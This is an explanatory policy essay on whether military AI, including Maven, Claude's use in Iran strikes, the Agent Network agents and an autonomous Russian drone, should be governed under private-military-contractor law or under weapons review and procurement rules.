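# Should Military AI Be Governed Like Contractors or Like Weapons?

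## What military AI does and what the question asks

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for tasks ranging from logistics and intelligence analysis to the choice of targets. Private companies build most of it, and many keep running and updating it after delivery. Two existing bodies of law deal with what armed forces buy from companies. Contractor rules are the treaties, statutes, codes and contract terms that govern, for the most part, the conduct of private military and security companies (PMSCs), which sell services such as guarding, training or operating weapons. Weapons rules are the legal reviews, testing, approval and procurement requirements that a weapon must pass, plus the law on its use. They mostly govern what a weapon can do and how soldiers may use it. The question is which of the two, if either, suits military AI.

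The question would have been odd for older military software, since a targeting computer is equipment. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) contrasts the narrow AI that the Pentagon fielded for years, which does one task and stays fixed, with generative models, which do many tasks and change constantly. A user tells a generative model what they want in ordinary language, and the model works out how to produce it. This is a little like giving work to a hired person, although the model is still software on a server. The Pentagon is also adopting these models quickly. Its January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release, and on 1 May it raised the number of AI vendors it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight.

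### Three kinds of military AI

A decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends options, such as targets, to a person who decides. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, built for the Pentagon by the data company Palantir. It grew out of a 2017 project that used computer vision to search drone video for possible targets. The version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to the think tank CSIS's explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Computer-vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video, and Maven draws a yellow box around each. A user can then pick a target, compare the forces that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result, all in one program. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps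 with about 20 people in its targeting cell performed as well as the 2003 Iraq war's cell of more than 2,000. Every US combatant command now uses Maven, as Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reported in September.

The United States used Maven heavily against Iran, which US and Israeli forces began bombing on 28 February 2026. CSIS puts the first day's strikes at more than 1,000 targets, ten times what was possible before Maven. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, puts the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. At one point Maven's users used about 20 billion tokens a day. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

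The language model in Maven at the time was Anthropic's Claude. Reports differ on what it did there. The Decoder, a technology news site, relayed a Washington Post account in which the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites the Wall Street Journal as listing target identification and simulated battles among Claude's uses. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), Claude is an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together and gives the operator a simpler way to use them, and it does not directly recommend targets. These accounts may be closer than they look, because "the system" in the Post's version could be Maven as a whole, but the public record does not settle what Claude did.

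An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its own intermediate actions and using software tools or machines. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a set of agents called Agent Network. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), describes the agents as continuously scanning intelligence and operational systems and turning what they find into options for commanders within seconds. Palantir and a newer firm, Lumbra, supply the agents. The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders make every decision.

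So the output is much the same as Maven's, a set of options for a person to choose from. But an analyst who queries a decision-support system has at least decided what to ask, whereas an agent that scans continuously selects many times an hour what to follow up and what to leave out. A commander who picks from three options may never learn of a fourth. Many Pentagon offices are starting to deploy agents, and Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports, after a conversation with a defence intelligence security official from outside the programme, that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

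These two kinds overlap in practice. Breaking Defense reports that Maven includes tools that let ordinary users build semi-autonomous agents for routine tasks, so the same product can be used as decision support or as an agent.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, the New York Times reporter Andrew Kramer reconstructs the attack from wreckage and from interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone experts. He reports that human operators programmed the drone to fly to that station, and that once it was close, its software picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The wreckage held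 an Nvidia minicomputer with terrain images for navigation and code that showed which kinds of object the drone would attack. The drones of this type that investigators examined had no antennas, so no pilot could have been steering them. In earlier Russian and Ukrainian models, a remote pilot chose the target and AI took over only for the final approach. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

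This kind of autonomy does not require AI, though. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the usual definition, which the Pentagon and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) share in substance, covers decades-old weapons such as missiles that home in on radar, missile-defence interceptors and even landmines. They think this definition is too broad for most purposes, but governments work with it, and in 2026 a UN expert group agreed on a similar one for lethal systems.

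The United States is reorganising to buy and use far more uncrewed systems. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, for which the Pentagon wants new legislation from Congress (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a first working version of the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command covers drones and robots in general, a wider category than autonomous weapons as lawyers define them.

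### What the law of war requires, and of whom

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, whatever technology is used. Three of its duties matter most here.

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object becomes a military objective when it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage.
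- Proportionality: even against a lawful target, an attack is illegal if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage that the attacker expects. The test looks at what the attacker could foresee, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach.
- Precautions: attackers must do what is feasible to check that the target is what they think it is, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be wrong.

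The fullest statement of these duties is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic duties as binding custom.

These duties fall on the parties to a conflict, meaning states and organised armed groups, and on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks. ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* states that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions on the use of force. This makes it hard to treat an AI system exactly like a contractor. IHL personally binds a hired guard who fires a rifle in a war, but software in the same position has no duties, so responsibility has to be traced to a person.

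Targeting often involves many people. Defense One describes the American process in six stages. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a no-strike list of places such as schools. Specialists match targets with munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff issue the orders. Pentagon policy still requires a human to select every target. Maven speeds up at least some of these stages without changing who is responsible for them.

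The first day of the Iran war showed how that can go wrong. A US missile hit a girls' primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the military base next door, and US intelligence data did not show that it had since become a school. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that AI's role in the strike is unclear and that US officials thought human error was the more likely cause. Defense One concludes that Maven let the process run faster than people could check it, but this is an inference from the outcome, and outdated records had led to civilian deaths long before Maven. On either reading, the duty to take precautions fell on people. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, names commanders, analysts and technicians as the people who must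 answer for it. Some of those technicians may be company employees if companies help to run the system.

The Zaporizhzhia drone is a simpler case in one respect. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at civilian objects such as gas-station pumps and tanks. If so, and unless the station was supplying Ukrainian forces, the breach of the principle of distinction came before the launch, when someone trained the software to attack propane tanks and someone else sent the drone to the station.

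### The system, the company and the service

People who propose to govern military AI "like a contractor" may be talking about any of three things. The first is the AI system itself, such as Claude on a classified network. The second is the company that supplies it, though Maven has several suppliers. According to RUSI, Anthropic made the model, Palantir built the platform and Amazon's cloud hosts it. The third is the service that the company provides for the system throughout the contract, which consists of licences, updates, integration work, support staff and terms of use.

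Contractor rules would mean different things for the system, the company and the service. The system would need written limits on what it may do, a supervisor, a record of its actions and a way to withdraw it from use. The company would be vetted and perhaps licensed, and it would have to report incidents and be liable for harm. For the service, the government would sign a contract for work (a performance contract) instead of one for goods (a procurement contract), then monitor the work the way it monitors other services.

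The examples above differ considerably on this point. Nvidia says the minicomputer in the Russian drone is a consumer product that it does not sell in Russia but that resellers offer widely. Nvidia has no contract with the Russian military to supervise and no service to withdraw, so contractor rules would have very little to apply to. Maven is the opposite case. According to RUSI, removing Claude from US defence systems means disentangling assets, personnel and knowledge. The model itself is replaceable, though. Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* reports Stanley's sworn statement that Grok, a model from Musk's company xAI, is already in use within Maven. A rule attached to the service would carry over when the model changed, while one attached only to the model would have to start afresh each time.

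Much of the disagreement over military AI comes from confusing the system with the service its supplier provides. The objection that software cannot stand trial is correct about the system but irrelevant to whether Palantir should need a licence. Suppliers can change a model's behaviour after delivery, which is a good reason to supervise the service but doesn't settle whether the system should also go through a weapons review, a state's legal check of a new weapon. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses of Claude also concerned the service, because it was about contract terms.

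### Agency in a functional sense

The case for contractor rules relies on the idea that some AI systems are "agency-like", but that term is ambiguous. Lundgren and Wood object to a rival definition that calls autonomous weapons "artificial agents". They argue that agency implies the ability to take responsibility for genuine choices, which only the machines of far-future science fiction would have. Yet their own definition of an autonomous system describes a machine that, once someone has switched it on, identifies and pursues processes that further a human-set goal, with no human input at the time. Calling such a machine agency-like in this limited sense is consistent with their view.

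In the functional sense useful here, a system is agency-like to the extent that it pursues goals, chooses how to pursue them and interprets open-ended instructions. An observer can check all three from the system's behaviour. Having all three does not imply that the system is conscious, should be a legal person or deserves blame.

Agency in this sense comes in degrees. A landmine has almost none. The Zaporizhzhia drone had some, since it found its own way and chose what to hit, but only from the kinds of object it was trained on. One Ukrainian expert called it "a preprogrammed tool". Small Wars Journal, an online military journal, describes planning agents that "actively sense, reason, and act" within command systems, and these have much more agency than the drone.

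The systems with the most agency are therefore not always the ones that fire. The drone carried explosives and had a narrow task, so it is easy to recognise as a weapon and hard to think of as a contractor. Agent Network, which has a broad task and no explosives, is the likelier candidate for contractor rules and may not count as a weapon at all.

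## The rules for private military contractors

Lawmakers and diplomats wrote most contractor rules with armed guards in mind, after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan showed how heavily the United States relied on contractors. The Commission on Wartime Contracting, which Congress created, counted more than 260,000 contractor employees working for the US government in and around the two countries in 2010.

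No treaty in force deals specifically with private military and security companies (PMSCs). The treaties on mercenaries mostly do not cover their staff, because a person must meet all six conditions in Additional Protocol I to count as a mercenary. One condition is not being a national of any party to the conflict, so an American guard working for the United States in Iraq could not qualify. PMSCs instead come under general international humanitarian law, two non-binding international texts, national statutes and the terms of each contract.

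### The Montreux Document

Seventeen states agreed on the Montreux Document in Montreux, Switzerland, in September 2008. Switzerland and the ICRC led the work. The United States, Britain, China, Iraq and Ukraine took part, but Russia did not. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' page *The Montreux Document* now lists 61 states and three international organisations as supporters. Support commits a government to little, since the text, printed in the ICRC's *The Montreux Document* (2009), is expressly not legally binding and creates no new obligations.

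The first half restates legal duties that states already have. It distinguishes the contracting state, which hires the company, from the territorial state, where the company works, and the home state, where it is registered. All three must do what is in their power to make the company respect IHL. They must also have criminal laws against grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, search for suspects, and try them or hand them over. The contracting state must make sure that the company's staff know the law and are trained in it. It may not hire a company for work that IHL reserves for state officials, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp. Signing a contract does not in itself make the state responsible for what the company does, but the state is responsible in some cases, such as when the company acts on its instructions.

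The document defines a PMSC broadly, as any business that provides military or security services, "irrespective of how they describe themselves". The listed services include armed guarding, detention, training and "maintenance and operation of weapons systems". A company that flies armed drones for an army, or only maintains them, is therefore a PMSC even if it calls itself a technology firm. Palantir is a harder case because Maven is not obviously a weapons system. But the list of services is open-ended, and any Palantir staff who help run a targeting programme in wartime are arguably providing a military service.

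The second half contains more than 70 good practices. The 23 for contracting states roughly follow the stages of a contract. The government first decides which services to keep for itself, considering whether the work could draw staff into direct participation in hostilities, the legal term for civilians joining in the fighting. It then looks at each bidder's past work, references, ownership and finances, checks the company and its staff for a record of serious crime, and avoids choosing on price alone. Staff should receive training before and during deployment in IHL, the use of force, local culture and how to handle complaints from civilians.

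The contract turns these criteria into obligations and extends them to subcontractors. It can require staff to carry identification, fire only in defence of themselves or others, and report immediately whenever they fire. The government should also have its own people on site with the authority to oversee the work, and the capacity to run independent audits and investigations. If something goes wrong, the government can fine the company, end the contract or bar the company from future ones. It can also remove a single employee and keep the rest, which is probably the quickest remedy because an official can do it within a day without going to court.

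These practices are recommendations, so no state has to follow any particular one, and no outside body checks whether the supporting states do. The Montreux Document Forum has existed since December 2014, but the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs describes it as a platform for informal exchange.

### The industry code and the UN draft

The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers is addressed to the companies themselves. Fifty-eight of them signed it in Geneva in November 2010, and by 2013 it had more than 700 signatories, when signing involved hardly any checks. Since then the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) has overseen the Code. Companies, governments and civil-society groups have equal numbers of seats on its board. Joining the association is more demanding than signing was, because companies must work towards certification, accept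 monitoring and let outsiders bring complaints. Membership is therefore smaller. In the early 2020s the association had somewhat over 100 member companies and a handful of member governments, including the United States, Britain and Switzerland.

Under the Code, guards may fire at people only to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to stop a crime that gravely threatens life. The association's heaviest sanction is expulsion, which mainly hurts companies whose clients insist on membership, as the US State Department has done for the firms that protect its diplomats. The Code is also narrower than the Montreux Document. It applies to guarding, detention and other work for which staff carry or operate a weapon, so it doesn't cover a company that only maintains weapons or supplies targeting software.

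Governments have been negotiating a firmer framework at the United Nations since 2017, when the Human Rights Council set up a working group on PMSCs. The council renewed the group's mandate in 2020 and 2023, as ICoCA (2025) said in a statement supporting the talks. The draft covers licensing, oversight, complaints and public transparency. The group discussed a revised fifth draft at its seventh session, in late April 2026. Governments have still not settled whether the result will be a treaty. Privacy International's *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies* quotes the group's formal task, which is to write a framework "without prejudging the nature thereof". For now, the draft is not binding on any government or company.

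In *Weapons, Private Military and Security Companies, and International Law*, a Geneva Academy paper on the fifth draft, Mosidze (2025) explains that the draft's Article 11 would oblige states to control how PMSCs buy, move and store weapons, and to stop them from using any weapon that international law forbids. A list in square brackets, which mark text still in dispute, includes "cyber weapons", and several delegations want to delete it.

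Contractor rules and weapons rules already overlap. When a company supplies an armed guard, contractor rules cover the guard and weapons rules cover the rifle. Both sets would also apply to a company that flies AI-guided drones. This case is realistic. Mosidze cites a 2024 report from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, which found that private military and security companies were involved in 9 per cent of drone incidents between 2018 and 2023, particularly in Africa.

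Privacy International, a campaign group, objects that the revised draft has too little on surveillance technology, which was a minor part of the industry when the talks began. The group also argues that a private company providing surveillance for military purposes is a PMSC. If governments accepted that reading, they would struggle to exclude firms like Palantir from the instrument, since much of what Maven does is find things in drone and satellite video.

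### Civilians who can become targets

Employees of private military and security companies are usually civilians under international humanitarian law. They stop being civilians if a state incorporates them into its armed forces, or if they belong to an organised armed group under that state's command. As civilians, they are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they directly participate in hostilities", in the Montreux Document's words. In a war between states, those who officially accompany the armed forces are entitled to prisoner-of-war status if the enemy captures them.

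Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act counts as direct participation in hostilities if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among people and objects that IHL protects. The harm must follow directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part. And the act must be designed to help one side at the expense of another. Defending an ammunition depot against enemy troops counts, as does passing on the coordinates for a particular strike, but guarding a warehouse against looters or building missiles in a factory does not. The US Defense Department has not adopted this guidance and weighs a looser list of factors, so allies may disagree about borderline cases.

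A civilian who joins the fighting does not commit a war crime merely by doing so, but the enemy may lawfully shoot that person for as long as they take part. Although a state may not prosecute captured enemy soldiers just for having fought, it may charge a civilian contractor with murder for killing its soldiers.

At an AI company, this rule applies to the staff. An engineer who adjusts a model during an operation so that it finds a particular group of targets may be participating directly in hostilities, even from an office in Virginia. A colleague who helped train the general model a year earlier almost certainly is not. The software has no civilian protection to lose, although the computers that run it can become a military objective.

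### What the United States will not outsource

American law restricts the outsourcing of inherently governmental functions. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines these as functions "so intimately related to the public interest" that government employees have to perform them. A 2011 policy letter from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House budget office, lists examples that include combat, the command of military forces, and security work with a significant potential to turn into combat. The Pentagon's staffing rules also reserve combat for the military, but they allow contractors to give technical advice on operating weapons systems, even in direct support of combat.

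Advice in general is much easier to outsource. Under the 1998 act, gathering information and making recommendations for officials is not normally an inherently governmental function. The 2011 letter allows a contractor to develop options as long as an official decides on the overall course and can override the contractor, but the contractor's role may not be so extensive, or its product so close to a finished decision, that it pre-empts the official's judgement.

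That test was written for human advisers, and it applies to contracts for services, so it may not cover software that the Pentagon buys as a product. It still fits the worry about Agent Network quite well. A commander who chooses within seconds from options that an agent has prepared formally makes the decision. But if the choice is only a formality, a human contractor in the agent's place would be doing work that the letter reserves for officials.

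Congress has set a stricter rule for interrogation. In 2009, after the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, it barred contractors from questioning detainees in military custody unless the defence secretary grants a short waiver. Contractors may still work as interpreters, report writers and computer technicians during interrogations.

### Rules on the use of force

American soldiers fight under rules of engagement, the military's orders on when and how its forces may use force. Once commanders have declared an enemy force hostile, soldiers may fire on its members on sight. Armed contractors work under narrower rules on the use of force. Federal regulations limit contractors who do security work for the Pentagon to "a defensive response to hostile acts or demonstrated hostile intent". If an enemy fighter walks past a checkpoint with a rifle slung over one shoulder, a soldier on duty there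 may be free to shoot, but a contractor has to wait until the fighter attacks or shows an intent to attack.

A standard Pentagon contract clause for staff deployed abroad lets any of them use deadly force in self-defence. Those who do security work may also use it when it reasonably appears necessary to protect the people or property that their contract covers. Nobody may carry a weapon without permission from the military command, and permission depends on training. The clause puts all liability for the use of a contractor's weapon on the company and the employee who used it. It also lets the contracting officer, the official in charge of the contract, order the company to remove and replace, at its own expense, anyone who endangers the mission or ignores the rules.

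A companion clause for security firms requires a report whenever their staff fire a weapon, come under attack, or kill or injure someone. It also requires the firms to follow an industry standard for managing security operations.

These rules would be fairly easy to adapt to an AI system that guards a base. It is much less clear how they would apply to one that plans strikes, because they are based on the assumption that contractors do not attack.

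### Criminal law and the Nisour Square killings

Most American criminal law applies only at home, so prosecutors may lack jurisdiction over a contractor who commits a crime abroad. The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000 (MEJA) partly solves this problem by letting federal prosecutors charge people who work for or accompany the armed forces overseas with any offence that would carry more than a year in prison on US federal territory. At first the act covered only the Defense Department's contractors. That left out the interrogators whom the company CACI supplied to Abu Ghraib, because the army had hired them through an Interior Department contract. In 2004 Congress extended MEJA to contractors of any agency, to the extent that their work supports the Defense Department's mission abroad. The act still excludes nationals and residents of the host country, who answer to the local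 courts.

Contractors can also be tried under military law. Until 2006 a court-martial could try civilians accompanying the forces only in a time of war, which the courts took to mean a declared war. Congress then added contingency operations, which included those in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2008 the army used the new power against Alaa Mohammad Ali, an interpreter with Iraqi and Canadian citizenship whom it accused of stabbing a colleague. Ali pleaded guilty to lesser charges, and the highest military court upheld the conviction in 2012 because Ali was a foreigner tried outside the United States. An American contractor would have a stronger objection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1957 and 1960 that the military could not try American civilians abroad in peacetime. The Court has never decided whether that rule covers an operation like the one in Iraq.

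The hardest test of MEJA came from a shooting in Baghdad's Nisour Square on 16 September 2007, when guards from the company Blackwater, who protected American diplomats, opened fire on cars and pedestrians. Iraqi investigators counted 17 dead, and the FBI found at least 14 of the killings unjustified. Iraq could not try the guards because the American-led occupation authority had given contractors immunity from Iraqi law for acts performed under their contracts.

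American prosecutors charged five guards in 2008, and a sixth pleaded guilty. A judge threw out the case a year later because prosecutors had relied on statements the guards made to State Department investigators under threat of losing their jobs. The Constitution forbids using such statements against the people who made them. An appeals court revived the case in 2011. In 2014 a jury convicted Nicholas Slatten of murder and three other guards, Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard, of manslaughter.

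The guards also argued that MEJA did not cover them because their contract was with the State Department. The appeals court rejected this in 2017, finding that their work had supported the military's mission in Iraq. But it ordered a new trial for Slatten and found the other three guards' 30-year sentences grossly disproportionate. After one mistrial, another jury convicted Slatten of murder in 2018, and a judge sentenced him to life in prison. The others received new sentences of 12 to 15 years in 2019. President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020.

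Some of this delay came from a gap in the law, because "supporting the mission of the Department of Defense" is a vague test that defendants can contest for years. The compelled statements were a failure of the investigation. The pardons did not result from gaps in contractor law, since a president can also pardon soldiers, and Trump had pardoned two army officers over killings in Afghanistan the year before.

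### The Abu Ghraib suit

Courts-martial convicted 11 soldiers over the abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib in 2003 and 2004, but no contractor faced criminal charges. Three Iraqis brought a civil suit against one contractor, CACI, in 2008 under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over certain violations of international law. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that years of appeals narrowed the case to two claims, conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment.

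The first jury, in April 2024, could not agree on a verdict. That November, a second jury found CACI liable and awarded each plaintiff $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, for a total of $42 million. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the verdict 2–1 on 12 March 2026.

Three months later, the Supreme Court's decision in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* undid the verdict. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) explains that since 2004 courts had been able to recognise a few modern human rights claims under the statute. In *Cisco*, the Supreme Court held that judges may not create new rights to sue over violations of international norms, because that is Congress's job. It left in place only the claims that lawyers knew in the eighteenth century: violations of safe-conducts, offences against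 ambassadors, and piracy.

The plaintiffs replied that CACI's conduct corresponded to piracy. They had some basis for this, as the Fourth Circuit had called the defendants "modern-day pirates" in March. On 28 August the same court rejected the argument in a short opinion and ordered the case dismissed. According to Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026), a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers, the dismissal is without prejudice, which in principle allows a new suit on other grounds. On 30 November the same lawyers announced in *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026) that the plaintiffs had asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict.

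The August ruling left intact the jury's findings about what CACI had done but removed the legal basis for suing over them. This is a plain case of missing law, which Congress could supply by statute. The gap also concerns technology companies directly. The plaintiffs in *Cisco*, who were Falun Gong members, accused the company of building a surveillance system that helped Chinese authorities find and torture them. A foreigner harmed by an American firm's targeting software would now face the same barrier, though claims under state law are a separate matter, which the Supreme Court took up in *Hencely v. Fluor*.

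Victims elsewhere do little better. UN Geneva (2022) reported that the UN's expert group on mercenaries devoted its annual report to the lack of access to justice and remedies for victims of mercenaries and PMSCs.

### Missing law and missing enforcement

It is hard to say how often contractors get away with crimes, because nobody knows how many they commit. The best-known American convictions for violence against Iraqi and Afghan civilians or detainees involve nine people. Five of them were at Nisour Square. Two worked for a Blackwater affiliate and fired on a car in Kabul in 2009, one shot an Afghan detainee in 2008, and in 2003 a CIA contractor beat a detainee who later died. Nine is very few compared with the 260,000 contractor employees in 2010 alone, which suggests that enforcement is weak, although many of those employees cooked, drove trucks or repaired equipment, and many were local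 people outside MEJA's reach.

On Christmas Eve 2006, an off-duty Blackwater employee shot and killed a bodyguard of Iraq's vice-president in central Baghdad. Blackwater fired him and flew him home within two days, with the State Department's knowledge. In 2010, federal prosecutors announced they would not bring charges. The witnesses and physical evidence were in a war zone several thousand miles away, and the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act (MEJA) gives prosecutors jurisdiction but does not provide investigators at the scene.

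MEJA may not cover a contractor who guards an American embassy in a country where the US military has no mission for the contractor to support. Since 2007, members of Congress have introduced bills to cover all federal contractors abroad, but none has become law. Internationally, there is no binding duty to license PMSCs and no body that can hear complaints against them. Contractors do have a duty not to kill civilians, because IHL binds them whatever their status.

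Wagner, the Russian group that fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries, shows how little contract rules can do when no client or home government wants to apply them. Mosidze reports that it took part in 298 violent events in Mali alongside the Malian army between December 2021 and June 2023. In the Central African Republic, it carried out punitive operations that hit both civilians and fighters. Arms exporters had sold weapons to that country's forces on the written condition that only those forces would use them, but Wagner's men used some of them. All of this was already illegal, and Wagner's record supports Mosidze's view that the Montreux Document and the Code have had limited effect partly because they lack enforcement mechanisms.

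Most measures in the Montreux Document depend on a client who can cancel the contract or a home state that can withdraw a licence. The governments of Mali and the Central African Republic hired Wagner to fight and had no wish to dismiss it for fighting. Russia never licensed Wagner, because Russian law bans mercenaries and makes no provision for private military companies. Yet in June 2023 President Putin said the state had fully financed the group. After its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, died that August, the Russian defence ministry moved much of Wagner's African business into a new force called Africa Corps, which took over from Wagner in Mali in 2025. The ministry runs Africa Corps itself, so it is hard to call the force a contractor.

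## The rules for buying and fielding weapons

Contractor rules mostly govern people already at work. Weapons rules start earlier, sometimes years before a soldier handles the weapon, and most checks come before it is first used in combat.

### From requirement to use

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that can destroy tanks 40 kilometres away. Officers write a requirement, which describes the military need. Engineers turn it into a specification, with figures for range, warhead, resistance to jamming and how often the drone may fail. The manufacturer builds the drone to the specification, and testers measure the drone against it. The specification can also give the manufacturer a defence if someone later sues over the design.

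In developmental testing, the manufacturer and the army's programme office check that the drone meets the specification. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use it in conditions close to combat. A drone can pass developmental testing and still fail operational testing, for example because a tired operator cannot tell which vehicle it has locked on to. For major programmes, a federal statute forbids full-rate production until initial operational testing is complete. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983, reports the results to Congress.

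Lawyers review an armed drone while engineers develop it. A senior official then approves production, and the army writes manuals, trains the users and issues the drone to units. If the army later fits a new warhead or seeker, engineers test the drone again. Lawyers must also review it again if the change affects what it does to people or its intended use.

These rules work reasonably well for weapons that stay the same. An artillery shell that passed its tests in 2020 will do much the same thing in 2026 if the army has stored it properly.

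### Article 36 and the weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires legal review of new weapons. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A state that buys a foreign weapon has the same duty as the state that developed it.

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine, but the United States, Israel, India and Iran are not. The article does not specify who should do the review or how, and states need not publish the results. Estimates of how many states have a regular review procedure range from about a dozen to about twenty. Others may review weapons in secret or case by case, and a country that buys only a few rifles has little to review. Still, most parties probably do not review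 weapons systematically, and they face no penalty for that.

The United States has reviewed its weapons since 1974, three years before Additional Protocol I was adopted. It does so under Pentagon policy and does not accept that customary law requires it. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) says that Article 36 of the protocol arguably reflects custom, which would bind non-parties too. The disagreement has little effect as long as American lawyers keep doing the reviews, but it would matter a great deal if a defence secretary wanted to stop them, because a secretary can change the policy by signing a new directive.

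American reviewers ask three questions. Does a specific rule ban the weapon, as with poison gas or blinding lasers? Would its intended use cause needless suffering? Is it inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody could aim it at a military target or limit its effects? They judge the weapon by its normal, intended use, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could murder someone with it.

Most weapons pass these tests easily. Assaad and Dorsey think that even Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli AI systems that suggested targets in Gaza, could in principle pass an Article 36 review. They are more concerned with how the systems are used than with how they are designed. Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that they spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked before authorising a strike, although they knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.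 The Israeli military replied that Lavender is only a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts verify every target. A reviewer can attach conditions to an approval, such as a minimum time for checking each target, but commanders have to enforce them.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomy

The United States has an extra layer of approval for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. In *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls the revision the first major update. But the revision was mostly a clarification, and the department's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), says the core did not change.

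Under the 2023 version, an autonomous weapon system needs "senior review". Three officials must approve it before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, it needs approval again, with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the one for research. Four groups of weapons are exempt:

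- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. Most guided missiles and remotely piloted drones belong here.
- Supervised systems that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles.
- Supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way. The 2023 revision added these.
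- Systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

To get approval for development, a programme must show that the weapon's design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must be able to finish its attacks within a set time and area, and otherwise stop or get the operator's input. The programme also needs safeguards against tampering, a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, it must show that the weapon worked in realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, that operators are trained and can understand its displays, and that lawyers have completed their review.

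The directive does not require a human to approve each strike. Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and commentators often cite this nonexistent rule. The directive therefore only partly explains the targeting process that Defense One described, in which a person selects every target. If the Pentagon let Maven select targets and launch weapons at them by itself, the system would need senior review, but the three officials could approve it.

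It is unclear how often the review happens. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one. Breaking Defense wrote in 2023 that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions or that the programmes that did had received waivers. The deputy defence secretary can waive most of the requirements "in cases of urgent military need", though not the legal review. Since 2024 a statute has required annual reports to Congress on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys, so lawmakers should know more than the public.

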